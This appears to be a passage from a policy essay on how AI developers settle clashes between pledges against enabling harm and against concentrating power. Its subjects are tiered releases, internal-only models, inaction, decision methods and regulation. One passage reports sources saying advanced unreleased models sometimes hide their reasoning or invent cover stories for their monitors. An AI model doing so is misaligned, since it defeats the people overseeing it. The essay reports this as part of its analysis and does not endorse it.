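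A developer can also give the public most of a model's abilities and limit the most dangerous ones to a few users. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 passes risky requests about subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

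Dividing the model in this way has a drawback. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. It also thinks nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around its safeguards. If someone finds a serious jailbreak, the developer again has to choose between wide access and safety.

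Anthropic still divides its models this way. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access for vetted security teams and life scientists, and the extension of Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are now debating a much tighter restriction. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees there no longer believe anyone can safely release their companies' strongest models. One proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models altogether.

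In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff were already using an unreleased model "heavily" for coding, work by AI agents and data generation. Anthropic replied that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't mean to release, so Model 2 is not evidence of a new policy to keep its best models for itself.

If developers kept their strongest models for internal use, customers couldn't misuse them, but the developers would have abilities that no customer, rival or government had. This might not prevent harm either. Unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, and Mills's sources say that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A developer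 that kept its models internal to comply with the prohibition on harm could therefore break both that prohibition and the one on concentrating power.

Some people hope for a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders access only through particular products, for example in science or mathematics. This would share some of the benefits, but the companies would still decide which problems anyone could use the models to solve.

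### Whether a developer can always do nothing

Someone defending a purely negative pledge can reply that prohibitions never really conflict. A person who has promised to stay out of both Paris and Rome at noon can keep both promises by staying at home, whereas promising to be in both cities guarantees a broken promise. In 1989 the philosopher Peter Vallentyne distinguished dilemmas in which someone has two duties and can't perform both from dilemmas in which morality forbids every option. If doing nothing is always possible and always permitted, the second kind can't arise. The majority that earlier forbade all four ways of releasing the model created such a dilemma only because it could also vote against withholding it.

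OpenAI has adopted a rule like this for its models. The October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* tells a model to "default to inaction" when two top-level principles conflict. This works well when a model is answering questions, because a refusal usually leaves the user no worse off. It works less well when a model is already carrying out a task. If it stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, doctors may be unable to read either copy.

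The developer often faces a conflict too. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check who was foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

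Suppose a developer has to make the same decision without an order. If it leaves the model on, it keeps supplying any attackers among its users. If it switches the model off, it takes a tool away from people who depend on it, including those defending against attacks. Both choices are actions that can cause harm. The developer can make switching off less harmful by preparing for it, for instance by keeping an older model available. Anthropic's other models stayed on in June.

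Inaction also carries risks when rivals keep building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that halting development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

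If Amodei is right about rivals, a developer that stops building AI may leave the world worse off, but that doesn't mean it would break a promise to "avoid enabling" harm or concentrated power. A developer doesn't enable a dictator's AI programme by closing its own. A pledge that only sets limits allows the developer to stop even when the results are terrible. Readers who find that unacceptable want the pledge to include a goal.

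A developer that withholds a model from customers but goes on using it is still acting. Doing nothing with the model would be much more demanding than cancelling a product launch. The company would also have to stop its own staff and agents from using the model, and perhaps delete it, since a stored model still gives its owner a power it could use later, and someone might steal it.

Alan Donagan, following Thomas Aquinas, argued in *The Theory of Morality* (1977) that people can find themselves with no permitted option only because of something they did wrong earlier. That is probably too strict for ordinary life, where bad luck can also leave people with no permitted option, but it fits a developer that trains a model without knowing how it could safely release, use or store it. Before training, there is no model for customers to depend on or for the company to keep for itself. The developer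 should therefore apply both prohibitions when deciding whether to train a model, while it can still easily do nothing.

### Leading the field and assisting a rival

OpenAI's Charter makes inaction harder because, besides its prohibitions, it states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective at addressing AGI's impact on society. A company that stopped training whenever the two prohibitions conflicted might soon fall behind. But the Charter presents leadership as a means to an end, so it's hard to see why OpenAI should stay in the lead when that would require it to harm humanity or concentrate power unduly.

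The Charter promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that is close to AGI and to assist it instead. This is meant to prevent a race that leaves no time for safety, but combining efforts can also concentrate power. Suppose three developers have 40%, 30% and 30% of the computing capacity for frontier models. If one of the smaller two lets the leader use its capacity, the leader controls 70%, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index rises from 3,400 to 5,800.

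The two parts of the promise raise different problems. If OpenAI only stops competing, it allows the leader to get further ahead. If it also hands over its researchers, chips and methods, it helps the leader directly, which counts as enabling. Calling the leader "value-aligned" doesn't settle whether the help is permissible, because a project can share OpenAI's values without answering to anyone else.

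OpenAI can probably keep both promises, because the Charter leaves the details of any assistance to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI could insist that the leading project accept inspectors from outside both companies and let a court or regulator suspend the work. If the project refused, OpenAI could stop competing without assisting, but it would then keep only half of its promise to do both.

### Four ways to settle a clash

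Some conflicts will remain after a developer has looked for safeguards, inspectors and ways to divide a model's abilities. The developer can settle these in four main ways: rank the two prohibitions, set a threshold for each, minimise the total number of violations, or refer the choice to a public authority.

To compare these in the running example, suppose that each way of releasing the model starts with some outside checks, so power becomes undue only if those checks fail. The developer's estimates below are invented for this example.

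| Who gets the model | Chance of grave harm | Chance of undue concentration |
|---|---|---|
| One government | 0.2% | 25% |
| Ten vetted firms | 0.5% | 10% |
| Everyone | 2% | 5% |
| No one, with use in-house | 0.2% | 40% |

The choice depends on the method, and on something the developer has to settle before using it.

| Method | What the developer must settle first | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the prohibitions | Which one comes first | One government if harm comes first, everyone if power does |
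| Set thresholds | The highest acceptable chance of each | Ten firms if the limits are 1% for harm and 15% for power, but no option if the limit for harm is 0.3% |
| Minimise total violations | How many undue concentrations are as bad as one grave harm | Everyone if the answer is 1, ten firms if it is 10, one government if it is 100 |
| Refer the choice | Which authority decides | Whatever the authority chooses, possibly itself |

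Under a strict ranking, the second prohibition matters only when the options do equally well on the first. The developer doesn't need a common scale for harm and power, or to add up anyone's gains and losses, to rank them. But if harm comes first, cutting the chance of grave harm from 0.21% to 0.2% would justify any increase in the risk of dictatorship. If power comes first, the developer would have to give everyone a dangerous model if that slightly reduced the risk of concentrated power. It is also not obvious which prohibition should come first. The Charter doesn't rank them, and the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave the two dangers almost the same average severity.

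Thresholds avoid these extremes and are already in use. When OpenAI's model Astra reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, OpenAI planned a broad release but limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The US government is also setting a threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the head of the National Security Agency to decide, using classified tests of cyber ability, which systems count as "covered frontier models".

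Both of these thresholds concern misuse. A developer without a threshold for power will restrict each dangerous model without having to ask whether the restriction goes too far. Adding a power threshold creates the problem in the table, where a strict enough pair of limits rules out every option. A looser pair can permit several options, which is less of a problem because the developer may choose any of them. Thresholds don't require anyone to express harm in terms of power, but the developer still has to count victims to decide how much harm counts as grave.

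Minimising total violations always produces an answer, but it requires a number, *w*, for how many undue concentrations are as bad as one grave harm. The developer multiplies each option's chance of harm by *w*, adds its chance of undue concentration, and chooses the option with the lowest score. Release to everyone scores 2*w* + 5, the ten firms 0.5*w* + 10, and the single government 0.2*w* + 25. Release to everyone is therefore best if *w* is below about 3.3, the ten firms are best if it is between about 3.3 and 50, and the government is best if it is above 50.

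Choosing *w* means weighing the people who might die in an attack against the people who might lose control of their government. A negative pledge was supposed to avoid this aggregation. Choosing *w* also turns both prohibitions into goals, which defenders of side constraints reject despite the paradox of deontology.

Altman comes close to this method when he imagines periods in which OpenAI will have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Some of these trades would break no promise. If OpenAI stopped everyone from asking how to culture a dangerous virus, people could do slightly less, but nobody would gain much power over them. Giving one agency exclusive use of a model, however, would concentrate power. Altman promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, which would let outsiders see the trade, but OpenAI would still decide how much empowerment to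 give up for more resilience.

### Letting a public authority decide

The last method takes the choice away from the company that profits from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei is proposing to slow a race his own company is winning. Altman also wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not just by AI laboratories.

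Like an elected government, the authority would combine people's values where needed, and the developer would only have to judge whether the authority is legitimate.

The events of June 2026 show how badly this can go. The government ordered controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It tested the technique and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

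According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That is a normal concern for a national government, but the Charter's promise is to humanity. The original order excluded every foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A government that can be one of the model's customers, as in the running example, may also be judging a case in which it stands to gain power.

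An authority can also return the choice to developers. Trump's executive order sets up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days' early access and choose trusted partners with it. Under the White House text, nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. In September six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of it as "police yourselves".

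In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes something stronger, modelled on aircraft regulation. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models, and the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He wants legal protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which would deal with much of what went wrong in June.

However, Amodei's proposal would let the authority block a release only because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Concentrated power isn't one of them, though Amodei worries about it at length elsewhere in the essay and suggests other laws to restrain the state. The authority could therefore stop a developer from giving a model to everyone, but it would have no reason to object if the developer then kept the model or gave it to one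 government.

A developer that wants to refer the choice should therefore look for an authority that can consider both prohibitions and hear from people outside its own country. No such authority exists yet. Until one does, the developer can give some weight to which mistakes it could correct. It can widen a restricted release later, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but it can't take back instructions for making a pathogen once a user has them. A restriction can also become permanent if the people with access use that access to entrench themselves. In the running example, this favours licensing the model to the ten firms for a few months and running it on the developer's own computers. Outside inspectors would be able to end the arrangement and would also monitor the developer's own use of the model.
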